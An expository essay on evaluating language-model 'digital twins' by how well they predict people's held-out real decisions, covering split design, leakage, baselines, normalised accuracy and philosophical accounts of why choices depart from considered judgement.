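# Testing a model of someone's considered judgement on their real past decisions

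## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Software that makes decisions for a particular person needs a model of what that person would want. One way to test the model is to check how well it predicts decisions the person has already made. A tester gives the model part of a record of the person's real decisions and has it predict the rest, which are called held-out choices. The share it predicts correctly is its choice accuracy. The model is usually a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers often call it a digital twin when it has data about one person and answers as that person would.

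People disagree about what a good score on this test means. Many who build such models want to know what someone would decide on reflection, but the record of past decisions shows only what the person actually did.

### An assistant that decides for someone

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a version of the test in which the model's decisions could cost people money. They asked adults in the United States to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries (lists of cash prizes with their probabilities). The participants knew that an AI agent would use these choices to decide for them in a new set of similar problems. They also wrote instructions for an agent in their own words. Ellis and Huang then gave one agent the 13 choices and another the written instructions, with both running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Finally, the participants faced 13 new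 problems themselves, and their answers were the held-out choices. The experimenters based the bonus on one decision drawn at random from the participant's own answers or from those of an agent.

Across 267 people, the agent given each person's earlier choices matched 74% of the held-out ones. The agent given the written instructions matched 71%, an agent with no information about the person matched 65%, and random guessing would match 50%. So most of the best agent's improvement over chance comes from general patterns in how people choose, and information about the particular person adds nine points. A conventional economic model that estimates each person's risk aversion from the same 13 choices did about as well, at 75%.

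Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, used a more everyday record than thirteen lottery choices. Fifteen participants downloaded their own Amazon histories. An agent read one year of orders, searches and shopping-cart activity, then ranked a list that mixed the person's real purchases from the next three months with 40 other products. In 86.6% of 351 trials, at least one real purchase came in the top five, and adding the person's Google and YouTube activity raised that to 90.0%. These figures can't be compared directly with the lottery results, because five tries at a list that might contain several right answers is a more lenient test than a single choice between two options.

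### Why real choices appeal as a yardstick

Real choices have consequences, which gives people a reason to mean them. Records of such choices can also cover far more decisions than interviews practically could. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains the histories of 2,000 accounts on a public prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if a given event happens. These histories include 141,445 final positions and 1,485,972 individual trades. The trades are in order, so a tester can let the model learn from the earlier ones and score it on the later ones.

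It is also hard for a person to tailor a past choice to please a tester. The traders placed their bets for their own reasons, without a benchmark in mind. In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang had to arrange for this by not telling participants that their second set of choices would be used to score the agents. Participants who knew might have made choices that matched their own instructions. An interview about what a person would want on reflection offers much less protection, since the person can give the answer that sounds best.

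There are few records of people's careful reflection. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. This is evidence of a gap between what people did and what they would endorse, but it is imperfect because a seventy-year-old knows things about their health, career and investments that no amount of thought would have told them at forty. Records of behaviour also don't contain people's reasons. As Wang and colleagues point out, a shop can see that someone searched for a laptop without knowing whether it was for work or a gift.

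### What counts as a considered judgement

The term "considered judgement" comes from moral philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) wanted to describe people's sense of justice and had to say which of their judgements the description should fit. He chose considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to get the answer right and the common excuses for a mistake do not apply. He excluded judgements that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other.

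He adds that similar criteria pick out considered judgements of any kind, so it is reasonable to apply the idea to decisions about money or health. But his criterion that excludes judgements where the person stands to gain one way or the other does not suit these decisions. Someone choosing a pension always has such a stake, and that is no reason to exclude the choice.

Rawls treats considered judgements as the starting point for reflection. They can still contain "irregularities and distortions", and a person may give up a few of them to fit an appealing theory of justice. He uses "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches after weighing the proposed theories and either revising their judgements or keeping them. He leaves open whether that state exists, whether each person has only one, and whether it depends on where their reflection starts or the course it takes.

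Ludwig and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably. By reflective equilibrium they mean the choice a person would make by applying their most considered judgement to the information available at the time. They have in mind ordinary decisions, such as how much to save, and they leave out most of the philosophical theory, including the weighing of rival theories. They say explicitly that the standard does not require omniscience, so a decision that was right when the person made it stays right even if it turns out badly or the person's tastes change. The standard applies to the decision and not the effort behind it, so someone who reaches the same answer in a second, or with a computer doing most of the thinking, also meets it.

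The test needs this everyday version, and "considered judgement" is the better name for it because it doesn't require a finished equilibrium. Here, a considered judgement is what a person would decide after careful thought, with the information available at the time and without haste, temptation or confusion. Rawls, by contrast, meant judgements that people have made under good conditions, and a tester could hope to find some of those in a decision record. A record includes what a person would decide after careful thought only where they happened to decide that way.

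*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition for social media. It defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. A test against past decisions has to drop the richer set of options, because the person chose from the options available at the time.

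### The error between choice and judgement

Ludwig and colleagues put the distinction into symbols. X stands for whatever bears on the decision, including the person's preferences and circumstances. D(X) is the choice the person makes. D\*(X) is the choice that is best for them given X, which is also the one they would make if they understood the situation fully, had all the information they could feasibly get, and thought it through. The error is the difference:

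ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Suppose a worker pays 3% of her salary into a retirement plan but on reflection would pay 8%. Her error is minus five percentage points. A colleague pays 6% but is about to be evicted, and on reflection would pay nothing for now. His error is plus six percentage points. For a yes-or-no decision, all that matters is whether the actual choice (D) differs from the one the person would make on reflection (D\*). A choice where they differ is a lapse, whatever the cause.

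Economists who rely on revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, take ε to be zero or close to it. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment does this by treating the participant's own choice as the right answer. Some of their problems show how much depends on that assumption. In one, a person chooses between a sure sum and an 80% chance of a larger prize. In another, both chances are a quarter as large, so the person chooses between a 25% chance of the smaller sum and a 20% chance of the larger. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, anyone who prefers the sure sum in the first problem should prefer the 25% chance in the second, but many people switch. Three quarters of the participants violated the theory at least once in problems of this general type.

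The paper calls such patterns biases in its introduction and later suggests that they may reflect richer preferences that are hard to put into words. If they are biases, ε is not zero and the agent gets credit for reproducing mistakes. The match rate can't be used to tell whether this has happened, because it would be the same if the patterns were preferences and there were no mistakes to reproduce.

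Nudging rests on a different assumption. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for instance by enrolling employees in a retirement plan unless they opt out. According to Ludwig and colleagues, its supporters assume that ε has the same sign for everyone (people save too little), or at least a known sign on average, and they accept that some people will end up worse off. The default that helps the worker at 3% hurts her colleague with the eviction notice, unless he notices and opts out. Even people who have discussed their finances with a consultant want different things. In an early savings programme the economists describe, 28% of these employees raised their contributions at once, 56% preferred to wait for their next pay rise, and 16% declined any increase.

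An ordinary recommender system, of the kind that suggests products or videos, offers people what others like them have chosen. It implicitly assumes that ε averages out to zero once it has taken the person and the situation into account, so that people choose correctly apart from some noise. If that is true, predicting choices is a good way to predict judgement. Suppose the worker would on reflection pay in 8% every year, and in practice pays 7%, 9%, 8% and 8%. A model that learns her average learns 8%. If she instead pays 3% every year, the model learns 3%, and more years of the same data will not bring it closer to 8%.

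In yes-or-no decisions, errors cannot cancel out, because they all point away from the considered answer. The nearest equivalent to assuming that errors cancel is to assume that, in each kind of situation, the person chooses as they would on reflection more often than not. Lazar and colleagues give a reason to doubt even this for some online behaviour, where many users complain about the heated tone of discussion but keep engaging with posts that provoke outrage.

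Anyone who reads choice accuracy as evidence about judgement is making the recommender's assumption, whether or not they say so. Ludwig and colleagues want to allow D\* to differ between people and also allow ε to be non-zero and have its own patterns, which none of the three approaches does. They concede that they then have to find out what D\* is. One of their proposals is to check whether a person's decision stays the same when the choice is presented differently.

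### Behaviour, judgement and permission

People can use a single figure such as 74% to answer three questions that call for different evidence.

Choice accuracy directly measures whether the model predicts behaviour, at least for decisions like the ones in the record. Yang and colleagues claim no more than this. In their "Belief prediction" task, the "belief" is the outcome in which the account ended up holding the largest position. The best model got 73.2% of cases right, against 53.1% for a baseline without personal history. Yang and colleagues state that their labels capture revealed behaviour, not private beliefs, and that the benchmark does not measure individual rationality. A trader may hold a position to offset a bet elsewhere, or may hold it while knowing that it is a bad idea.

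Judgement accuracy is the share of the same cases in which the model's prediction matches D\*. To compute it, a tester needs evidence about D\* other than the choices themselves. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, show why the difference between predicting choices and predicting judgement could matter in practice. They asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to say which of their data they would let it share with tools such as a travel-booking service. A model that learned from these answers predicted people's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

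The researchers also listed the data each task required, and no participant's permissions matched the list completely. Oversharing was much more common than withholding. When people wrongly thought a task needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. The list is a poor guide to the judgement of someone who withholds a passport number on principle. But sharing data because of a false belief about what a task needs is much harder to defend as a considered choice, and an assistant that copied that choice would share the same data.

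A poor score can rule out letting the model act for the person, but a good score isn't enough to justify it. Much depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone can undo it. In Ellis and Huang's example, an assistant told to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington picks a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. It also matters which decisions the model gets wrong. Their agent scored 74% overall, with 99% on easy problems, where one lottery was plainly better or worth far more on average, and about 70% on the rest. Someone might sensibly let the agent make the easy decisions and keep the others. Wu and colleagues raised their model's score to 94.4% by letting it answer only when its confidence was high, and their design lets users reject its decisions.

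A person's consent to let a model decide for them is separate from the model's accuracy, and only weak evidence of it. Ellis and Huang let participants choose which of two agents would decide for them. Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% chose the more accurate one, which the experiment could not distinguish from guessing. Even a model that predicted someone's considered judgement perfectly should not act on it if that person wants to make the decision themselves.

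## How held-out accuracy is measured and what scores have been reached

Before running a model, a tester has to decide which past decisions to hide, what the model may read, how to score a prediction that is nearly right, and what to compare the result with. These choices can matter more than which model is used. The same digital twins have looked like close copies of the people they model in one evaluation and barely better than generic guesses in another.

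### Which decisions to hide

The simplest method is a random split, in which the tester hides a random share of the decisions, such as a fifth, and gives the model the rest. This is fine for a set of unrelated lottery problems that someone answered in one sitting, but it is a poor choice for a diary, an email archive or a purchase history, because the model is then given information from after the decision it has to predict. For example, if the tester hides someone's decision to accept a job in May but leaves in a June email about the new commute, the model can get the answer right without understanding the person.

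A split by date avoids this problem. The tester picks a cut-off date, lets the model learn from everything before it, and scores its predictions of what came after. Wang and colleagues split their Amazon histories this way. This is also closer to how people would use such a model, since an assistant has to predict decisions that haven't happened yet. The drawback is that people change, so a low score could reflect a change in someone's life rather than a bad model. For example, what parents bought in the year before a child was born may be a bad guide to what they buy afterwards.

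Telling the model the date or what was happening at the time doesn't seem to help much. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built digital twins of people who had answered repeated surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied whether the instructions to the model mentioned the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. One model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, had an accuracy between 0.765 and 0.770 in every version.

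A tester can also hold back a whole topic or study to see whether the model works on questions unlike any it has learned from. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested Socrates, a language model that other researchers had trained further on 170 social-science studies, with 40 more held back. One version of Socrates explained 7.57% of the differences between people who answered the same question in the training studies, but only 0.73% in the held-back studies. A model without the extra training explained 1.50% and 1.77% respectively, so the training had helped only with studies that Socrates had already seen.

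The right split depends on the job. An assistant that reorders groceries will face the same decisions repeatedly. One that chooses a medical treatment will probably face a decision the person has never made, and only a split that holds out whole kinds of decisions can test for that.

### Hints that survive the split

A date cut-off removes later records but leaves near-duplicates of the test decisions. If someone buys the same coffee every month, a model that has seen eleven orders will predict the twelfth. That is a legitimate success if the aim is to predict coffee orders, but it is no evidence that the model could predict whether the same person would move house. A tester can count each recurring decision once, or report results for new and repeated decisions separately.

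Interview transcripts can also contain hints. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one scored question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no workplace supervisor. A twin that can look up answers and draw simple inferences is useful, but its score on those questions is weak evidence of how well it would predict decisions the person never discussed.

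The language model may also have read about the test itself. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment and none in a newly designed one. The model had probably learned from its training text how people behave in the classic experiment. A test that relies on well-known experiments can therefore make a model look better at predicting people than it is.

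### What counts as a match

For a choice between a few options, the usual metric is choice accuracy, also called the hit rate. For answers on a scale, most studies of digital twins give partial credit. They divide the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This method is generous, since a twin that always answers 4 on that scale scores at least 0.5 on every question.

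Hit rates also don't reflect a model's confidence. If someone picks option A 80% of the time, a model that gives A a probability of 0.8 and another that gives it 0.99 will both predict A every time and score 80%. Log loss distinguishes them. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over the held-out choices, so lower is better. The first model's log loss is 0.50 and the second's is 0.93, because the second gave only a 1% chance to the option the person picks one time in five. The difference matters for an assistant that acts alone when it is confident and otherwise asks. For 200 of their participants, Park and colleagues used a related measure, the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the stated probabilities.

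Neither kind of metric shows directly whether a model can tell people apart. To test that, one can measure, for each question, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their own lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only the demographics might both answer 3, while twins with more personal data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so accuracy is the same in both cases, but only the second pair of answers shows which person feels less in control.

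A high correlation is easier to reach when it is calculated across questions for each person than across people for each question. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that family is important than that they enjoy being insulted, so a model with no information about a particular person would still get that ordering right. Peng and colleagues point out that an early version of the interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, and that it reported much higher correlations than theirs.

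### What a model scores without knowing the person

Park and colleagues tested their twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey that covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. Random guessing gets 35% of these right, always giving the sample's most common answer gets 59.3%, and a twin that knows only someone's demographics gets 60.4%. That twin scores 25 points above random guessing but only about one point above the most common answer, so comparing it with random guessing overstates how much knowing the person's demographics helps.

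A second useful baseline is the same language model with no personal data, like the uninformed agent in Ellis and Huang's experiment. For recurring decisions, the tester also needs a habit baseline, which predicts that the person will do what they did last time or what they do most often. For example, if a model of someone's coffee orders beats the majority baseline but does no better than predicting the same order as last month, it has little value.

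A high score is not evidence that a twin captures anything specific to the person if a baseline that uses no information about that person, such as the most common or average answer, does just as well. It is fair to object that calculating these baselines requires other people's answers to the hidden question, which the twin never sees, but this doesn't make the high score better evidence. Ahn and colleagues mention another research group that left such baselines out of its comparison for this reason. If a decision is so unusual that nobody else has faced it, no such baseline exists, and a twin might be the best predictor available.

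### Dividing by the person's own consistency

When the participants in the interview study answered the General Social Survey questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. It seems unfair to expect a model to predict people's answers better than they reproduce them, so researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest consistency. A model with 69.4% accuracy would then score about 87%.

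A model can score above 100% on this measure. Suppose someone faces the same choice repeatedly and picks A 80% of the time, with each choice independent of the last. Two of their choices agree if both are A (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are B (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so their test-retest consistency is 68%. A model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or about 118%. It exceeds the person's own consistency because it gives the most likely answer every time, while the person's choices vary. In general, if someone picks their favoured option with probability p, the retest figure is p² + (1 − p)² and the best possible hit rate is p. The hit rate is higher unless the person always makes the same choice (p = 1) or picks each option equally often (p = 0.5).

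How far the true limit lies above the retest figure depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across the questions. Suppose the survey had only yes-or-no questions and everyone was equally unreliable on all of them. A retest figure of 79.5% would then mean that people gave their usual answer about 88% of the time, so a perfect model could score about 88%. Suppose instead that people were completely stable on 59% of the questions and answered the other 41% at random. The retest figure would again be 79.5%, but no model could be expected to score higher than that. A single retest can't distinguish these cases. Memory can also inflate the retest figure, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it for the sake of consistency.

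Dividing by the retest figure also doesn't correct for guessing. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of 71.72% for its twins and a retest figure of 81.72%, a ratio of about 88%. Random guessing on the same questions scored 59.17%, which becomes about 72% after the same division, so 72% is the baseline for judging the twins' 88%.

A more basic difficulty for measuring considered judgement is that a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent. Toubia and colleagues held out 88 questions, most of them from 16 experiments on biases in reasoning, and had participants answer them all again later. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but itself kills 5%. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine on each occasion. If refusing was a mistake, everyone who refused twice raised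 the retest figure by repeating it. Normalised accuracy allows for random error but not for systematic error, which recurs in recognisable conditions, so a model has to reproduce the systematic errors to get a full score.

### Scores on survey answers

The table gives the main results. The studies define accuracy differently, so the useful comparisons are within each row. The figures for Twin-2K-500 are recalculations by Ahn and colleagues and differ slightly from the originals.

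| Study | What the model predicted | Twins | Without knowing the person | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 150 survey questions | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | Survey questions on biases and product prices | 72.7% | 75.6% (average answer) | 81.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | 164 outcomes in 19 new studies | 74.8% | 73.4% (model with no personal data) | Not measured |
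| Park and colleagues | Choices in five games for real money | Average error 0.29 | Average error 0.28 (average choice) | Average error 0.21 |

The interview study's often-quoted normalised accuracy of 85% comes from its first version, in 2024. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer language model, and reports raw accuracy first. Twins that read only the interview got 69.4% of the survey questions right, and twins that also read the person's answers to other survey questions got 72.8%. Dividing by the retest figure gives normalised accuracies of about 87% and 92%. Always giving the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale, so most of the 85% can be reached without any information about the individual.

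Twins with only the interview still closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. Twins with both sources closed two thirds of it, and those with only demographics closed about a twentieth. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' interviews and those participants' answers to the target questions reached 75.2%.

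The results from Twin-2K-500 are much less favourable. This public dataset covers 2,058 Americans who answered about 500 questions on their personality, abilities, finances and habits of reasoning. Its twins, a language model's simulations of the participants, reached 88% of retest accuracy, which made them look nearly as good as a repeat interview. Ahn and colleagues then predicted each participant's answers using the average of other people's answers to the same question. In their recalculation, this average reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, higher than the twins' 89.0%.

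Peng and colleagues, mainly at Columbia University, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news. The researchers compared the answers of the 1,784 people who took part with those of their twins on 164 outcomes. Accuracy was 0.748 for twins with the full personal record, 0.746 for twins with 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 for the language model with no personal data. Random answers scored 0.629. The difference between the full record and the demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. The full record helped modestly in telling people apart, with an average correlation across people of 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone and 0.080 for no personal data.

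These twins ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The Columbia team also tried several others, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best overall results came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

Ahn and colleagues made a starker comparison using the answers from the Columbia studies. They subtracted the average answer to each question from both the twins' answers and the real ones, which left how far each departed from the average. The twins' departures explained 3.05% of the variation in people's departures, while people's own retest explained 54%. The twins' figure fits the Columbia result, since squaring a correlation of 0.20 gives 4%. The twins contained some real information about their originals, because when the researchers shuffled them among the participants 10,000 times, the best shuffled result was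 only 0.028%.

The 54% is uncertain because Ahn and colleagues took it from the same participants' retest on Twin-2K-500. Participants answered the questions in the new studies only once, so their consistency on those questions is unknown. A revised version of the paper, which uses the setting with randomness turned off, reports 4.44% for the Columbia studies and 5.28% for Twin-2K-500, where the limit is 61.2%. The gap is wide on any of these figures.

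This limit is a real one, unlike the retest figure for hit rates, at least if the part of an answer that changes between occasions is pure noise. In that case, the correlation between people's first and second answers equals the share of the variation that is stable, and no model can explain more than that share. A person's earlier answer explains less because it also contains noise. With a correlation of 0.612, it explains about 37% of the variation in the later answer.

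Most of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500 was specific to particular questions. Some people tend to answer high or low on everything, but this accounted for only 6.4% of the variation, while differences on individual questions accounted for 54.8%. Someone might be unusually keen on one policy and unusually hostile to another, and you couldn't tell which from a description of their personality. Where a person had answered the same question before, the simple baseline of reusing that answer recovered 58% of this question-specific variation, while the language model twin recovered 10%.

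The interview study probably got better results largely because the hidden questions were close to what the model had read. The two-hour interviews covered each person's life, family and views on society, and the survey asked about religion, family and politics. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data, where the language model did far better on ten policy questions than on the rest. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 hidden questions from the same survey. Their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best average correlation was 0.590, about three times the Columbia figure. It is harder to say how much the newer model in the interview study contributed, because the Columbia team did not test Claude Opus 5.5.

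The Columbia twins were also often more rational than the people they stood for, and a test against past choices takes points off a twin for choosing better than its original did. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when their originals got them wrong. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. In the vaccine question from Twin-2K-500, only 4% of the twins refused, compared with about 45% of the people. Zhang and Ma tested six language models on the same dataset, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that the human participants had shown.

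### Scores on real behaviour

Apart from the games in the last row of the table, all of these targets are answers to questions. Some of the questions are about behaviour, such as whether the person would buy a product at a given price or share an article, but respondents don't have to act on their survey answers. Scores on these answers therefore measure how well a model predicts what people report about themselves.

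Park and colleagues had their participants play five games for real money. In one of them, the dictator game, a player receives a sum and decides how much to give to someone else. Personal data did not help predict this choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.29 for twins with the interview and survey answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The twins with interviews or survey answers were worse at telling people apart, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.56 for demographics. Participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so much of the stable behaviour remained unpredicted. The researchers attribute the failure to the twins' tendency to choose closer to what would earn the most money. Training a model on other participants'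 choices lowered the error to 0.24, but only by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, by contrast, personal information did help, and the agent had seen the person make choices of almost the same kind. This suggests that past choices help an agent predict similar choices more than a life story does, but the two experiments differ in many other ways. Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*, a trade magazine article, similarly reports that when predicting household shopping, adding personality profiles to records of behaviour made predictions worse in every model tested. The article suggests that the models followed the profile even where it conflicted with the household's purchases.

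Wang and colleagues' top-five test, which mixed a person's real purchases with 40 other products, is easier to pass when the list contains more real purchases. Picking five products at random would succeed 12% of the time with one real purchase on the list and 46% of the time with five. A success is therefore more impressive for someone who buys little than for someone who buys a lot. The test is also easier when the other products are easy to rule out, such as a dog collar for someone without a dog.

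Other work on purchases suggests that language models struggle to capture the differences between shoppers. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* used data from about 268,000 Amazon reviewers to map their product preferences and placed simulated shoppers on the same map. The simulated shoppers were less varied than the real ones, even when the researchers based them on real behaviour. Ahn and colleagues also cite a study by Moon and colleagues in which no model was better at predicting how many items people bought than a baseline that only matched the overall distribution of quantities.

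Purchases are mostly small decisions. For larger ones, such as whether to marry, emigrate or change career, a tester could use an autobiography. The model would read the first half and predict the decisions the author describes in the second. These decisions are real, and an autobiography can describe them in more detail than a survey or shopping history.

But an autobiography is already a reflective account, because the author chose which decisions to include and explained them years later, knowing how they turned out. The first half may also foreshadow the second, so splitting the book in the middle is not equivalent to splitting it by date, even if the chapters run in order. If the author is well known, the language model's training data may have included the whole book, and the tester would need to check how well the model predicts decisions in the second half without being given the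 first.

A match with the book is therefore hard to interpret. The author may have left out decisions they regret, or given reasons for them that made sense only afterwards. This could make the book closer than a purchase history to what the author would endorse. It would still not be a record of considered judgement in the sense needed here, because the author knew things while writing that they did not know when they decided.

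## How a real choice can depart from a person's considered judgement

A record of past decisions doesn't show which were lapses or what caused those lapses. The cause matters because a model can learn to predict some kinds of lapse but not others.

An office worker might prefer, on reflection, to eat fruit in the afternoon, but buy a chocolate bar at half past four. Her receipt doesn't show why. To find out, a tester has to change one thing about the situation and see whether she still buys the chocolate.

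### Seven causes of a lapse

The simplest cause is random error. A person might press the wrong button on a vending machine, or care so little about the difference that their choice varies from day to day. If a tester gave them the same choice many times under the same conditions, their errors would follow no pattern. With a large group of people, a tester can check for a pattern using only two occasions. If each person picks fruit with probability p each time, and the two picks are independent, the chance of fruit followed by chocolate is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of chocolate followed by fruit, so about as many people should switch one way as the other. If nearly all the switches are in the same direction, random error can't be the main explanation.

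She might instead choose out of ignorance, for example because she thinks the bar has half as much sugar as it does. We can test this by telling her the right figure and seeing if she then buys fruit. Her purchase counts as a lapse only if she could have found out the right figure at the time, because considered judgement is based on the information available then. If the manufacturer printed the wrong figure on the wrapper, buying the bar was a reasonable decision.

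To test for framing, a tester keeps the facts the same and changes the presentation. For example, a canteen could swap the chocolate at eye level with the fruit on the shelf below. If a customer who bought chocolate before the swap buys fruit after it, and she doesn't care which shelf her food comes from, one of her two choices departed from her considered judgement, although the test doesn't show which. Other biases don't depend on presentation. If someone always expects to exercise more than she does, a tester can detect this by comparing her forecasts with what she later did.

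People acting on impulse give extra weight to whatever is immediately available. To test whether impulse affected someone's choice of snack, a researcher can offer her the same options in advance, or when she isn't hungry. If she picks fruit for next Tuesday but chocolate whenever it is in front of her, impulse is a likely cause.

She may buy the bar out of habit, because she always buys one at that time, even if she doesn't much want it. A tester could pay her to skip it for a month and then stop paying. If she had been buying on impulse, she should go back to chocolate at the next temptation, but if it was habit, at least some of the change should last. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, did the reverse and paid people to attend a gym a number of times in one month. Attendance stayed higher after the payments ended, and the whole effect came from people who had not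 been regular gym-goers. A person may want a habit like this, so a habitual choice is a lapse only when the person would choose differently if they stopped to think.

Akrasia means acting freely and intentionally against what one judges best at that moment. The worker acts this way if she knows that fruit would be better today, could easily take it, and buys the chocolate anyway. One can test for akrasia by asking her, as she pays, what it would be best to do. If hunger has led her to believe that chocolate really is the better choice today, she is acting on impulse but not akratically.

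A person acting under compulsion couldn't have chosen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) illustrates the difference between compulsion and temptation with an example from J. L. Austin. R. M. Hare thought that Medea, in the Greek myth, was literally unable to resist her passions. Austin replied to this way of thinking by describing a guest at a college dinner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each person. The guest gives in to temptation, but calmly and without losing control. Gary Watson and August Gorman proposed testing for compulsion by asking whether the person acts to satisfy a desire or only to get rid of it. Another test is whether an ordinary incentive would have stopped them. Neither test is precise, and Gorman argues that there is no sharp boundary between compulsion and temptation in conditions such as addiction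 and Tourette syndrome.

A single purchase can have several of these causes. The worker may be hungry, used to buying chocolate at that hour, and standing at a shelf where it is the easiest thing to reach.

### Changes of mind and forced choices

Some apparent lapses are reasonable changes of mind. A worker might plan to eat fruit, then buy something more filling after learning that dinner will be three hours late. To tell such a change from a lapse, a tester can ask her what changed between the plan and the purchase and, once the temptation has passed, whether she still agrees with the purchase. Her answers are only moderately good evidence, because people often find reasons afterwards for what they did.

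In other cases the person's options are limited. If the machine sells only chocolate, or fruit costs more than she can afford, the chocolate may be the best choice she has. She would face the same limits if she followed her considered judgement, so buying the chocolate isn't a lapse. A researcher can test this explanation by providing the fruit or the money to buy it. If she then switches to fruit, the shortage explains her earlier purchases; otherwise they have another cause.

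A forced choice can still mislead a model. Someone who takes a badly paid job because the rent is due may be making the decision they would make on reflection. But a model that infers from this that the person doesn't care much about pay will make bad predictions once that person has some savings.

### Davidson's puzzle about akrasia

Some philosophers have denied that akrasia is possible. Hare argued that sincerely judging that you ought to do something involves telling yourself to do it, and that you can't sincerely accept that command and disobey it if you are able to obey. If he was right, every free choice in a record shows what the person judged best at that moment, though that judgement might have been hurried or misinformed, and so not a considered one.

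In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Donald Davidson tried to explain how people can act against their better judgement without giving up the link between judgement and action. He defined an akratic act as an intentional act by someone who believes that an alternative is open to them and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. He found two principles plausible, and together they seem to make such acts impossible. Suppose the choice is between going home and having another drink:

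1. If someone wants to go home more than they want another drink, and believes they are free to do either, then they will go home if they intentionally do one or the other.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to go home than to have another drink, they want to go home more.
3. Some people have another drink intentionally although they judge, all things considered, that it would be better to go home.

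The second principle implies that a person who judges it better to go home wants to go home more than they want to have the drink. The first then implies that they won't intentionally have the drink instead. But Davidson was certain that some people do, which is the third statement.

His solution is that the second and third statements are about different kinds of judgement. The third is about an all-things-considered judgement, which is conditional. Given all the reasons the person has weighed, going home looks better. The second is about the unconditional judgement that going home is better. A person can make the conditional judgement without making the unconditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a detective who sees that the evidence as a whole points to one suspect but hasn't concluded that he is guilty. The drinker is in the same position about going home, so all three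 statements can be true.

On this account the drinker is irrational, but does not contradict themselves. Davidson thought that rational people follow what he called the principle of continence, which is to do what they judge best on all the available relevant reasons. The drinker has a reason to drink, such as enjoyment, but by their own standards they have no good enough reason to drink rather than go home.

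Many later philosophers find Davidson's solution too narrow. Michael Bratman describes a man called Sam who has drunk much of a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam says that it would be best to stop, and he means it without qualification, yet he keeps drinking. Davidson has to say that Sam has not made the unconditional judgement, but nothing in the story suggests this. *Acting against your better judgement* (2020) tries to save the approach by treating the better judgement as unconditional, but made from a rational perspective that the person considers the right one.

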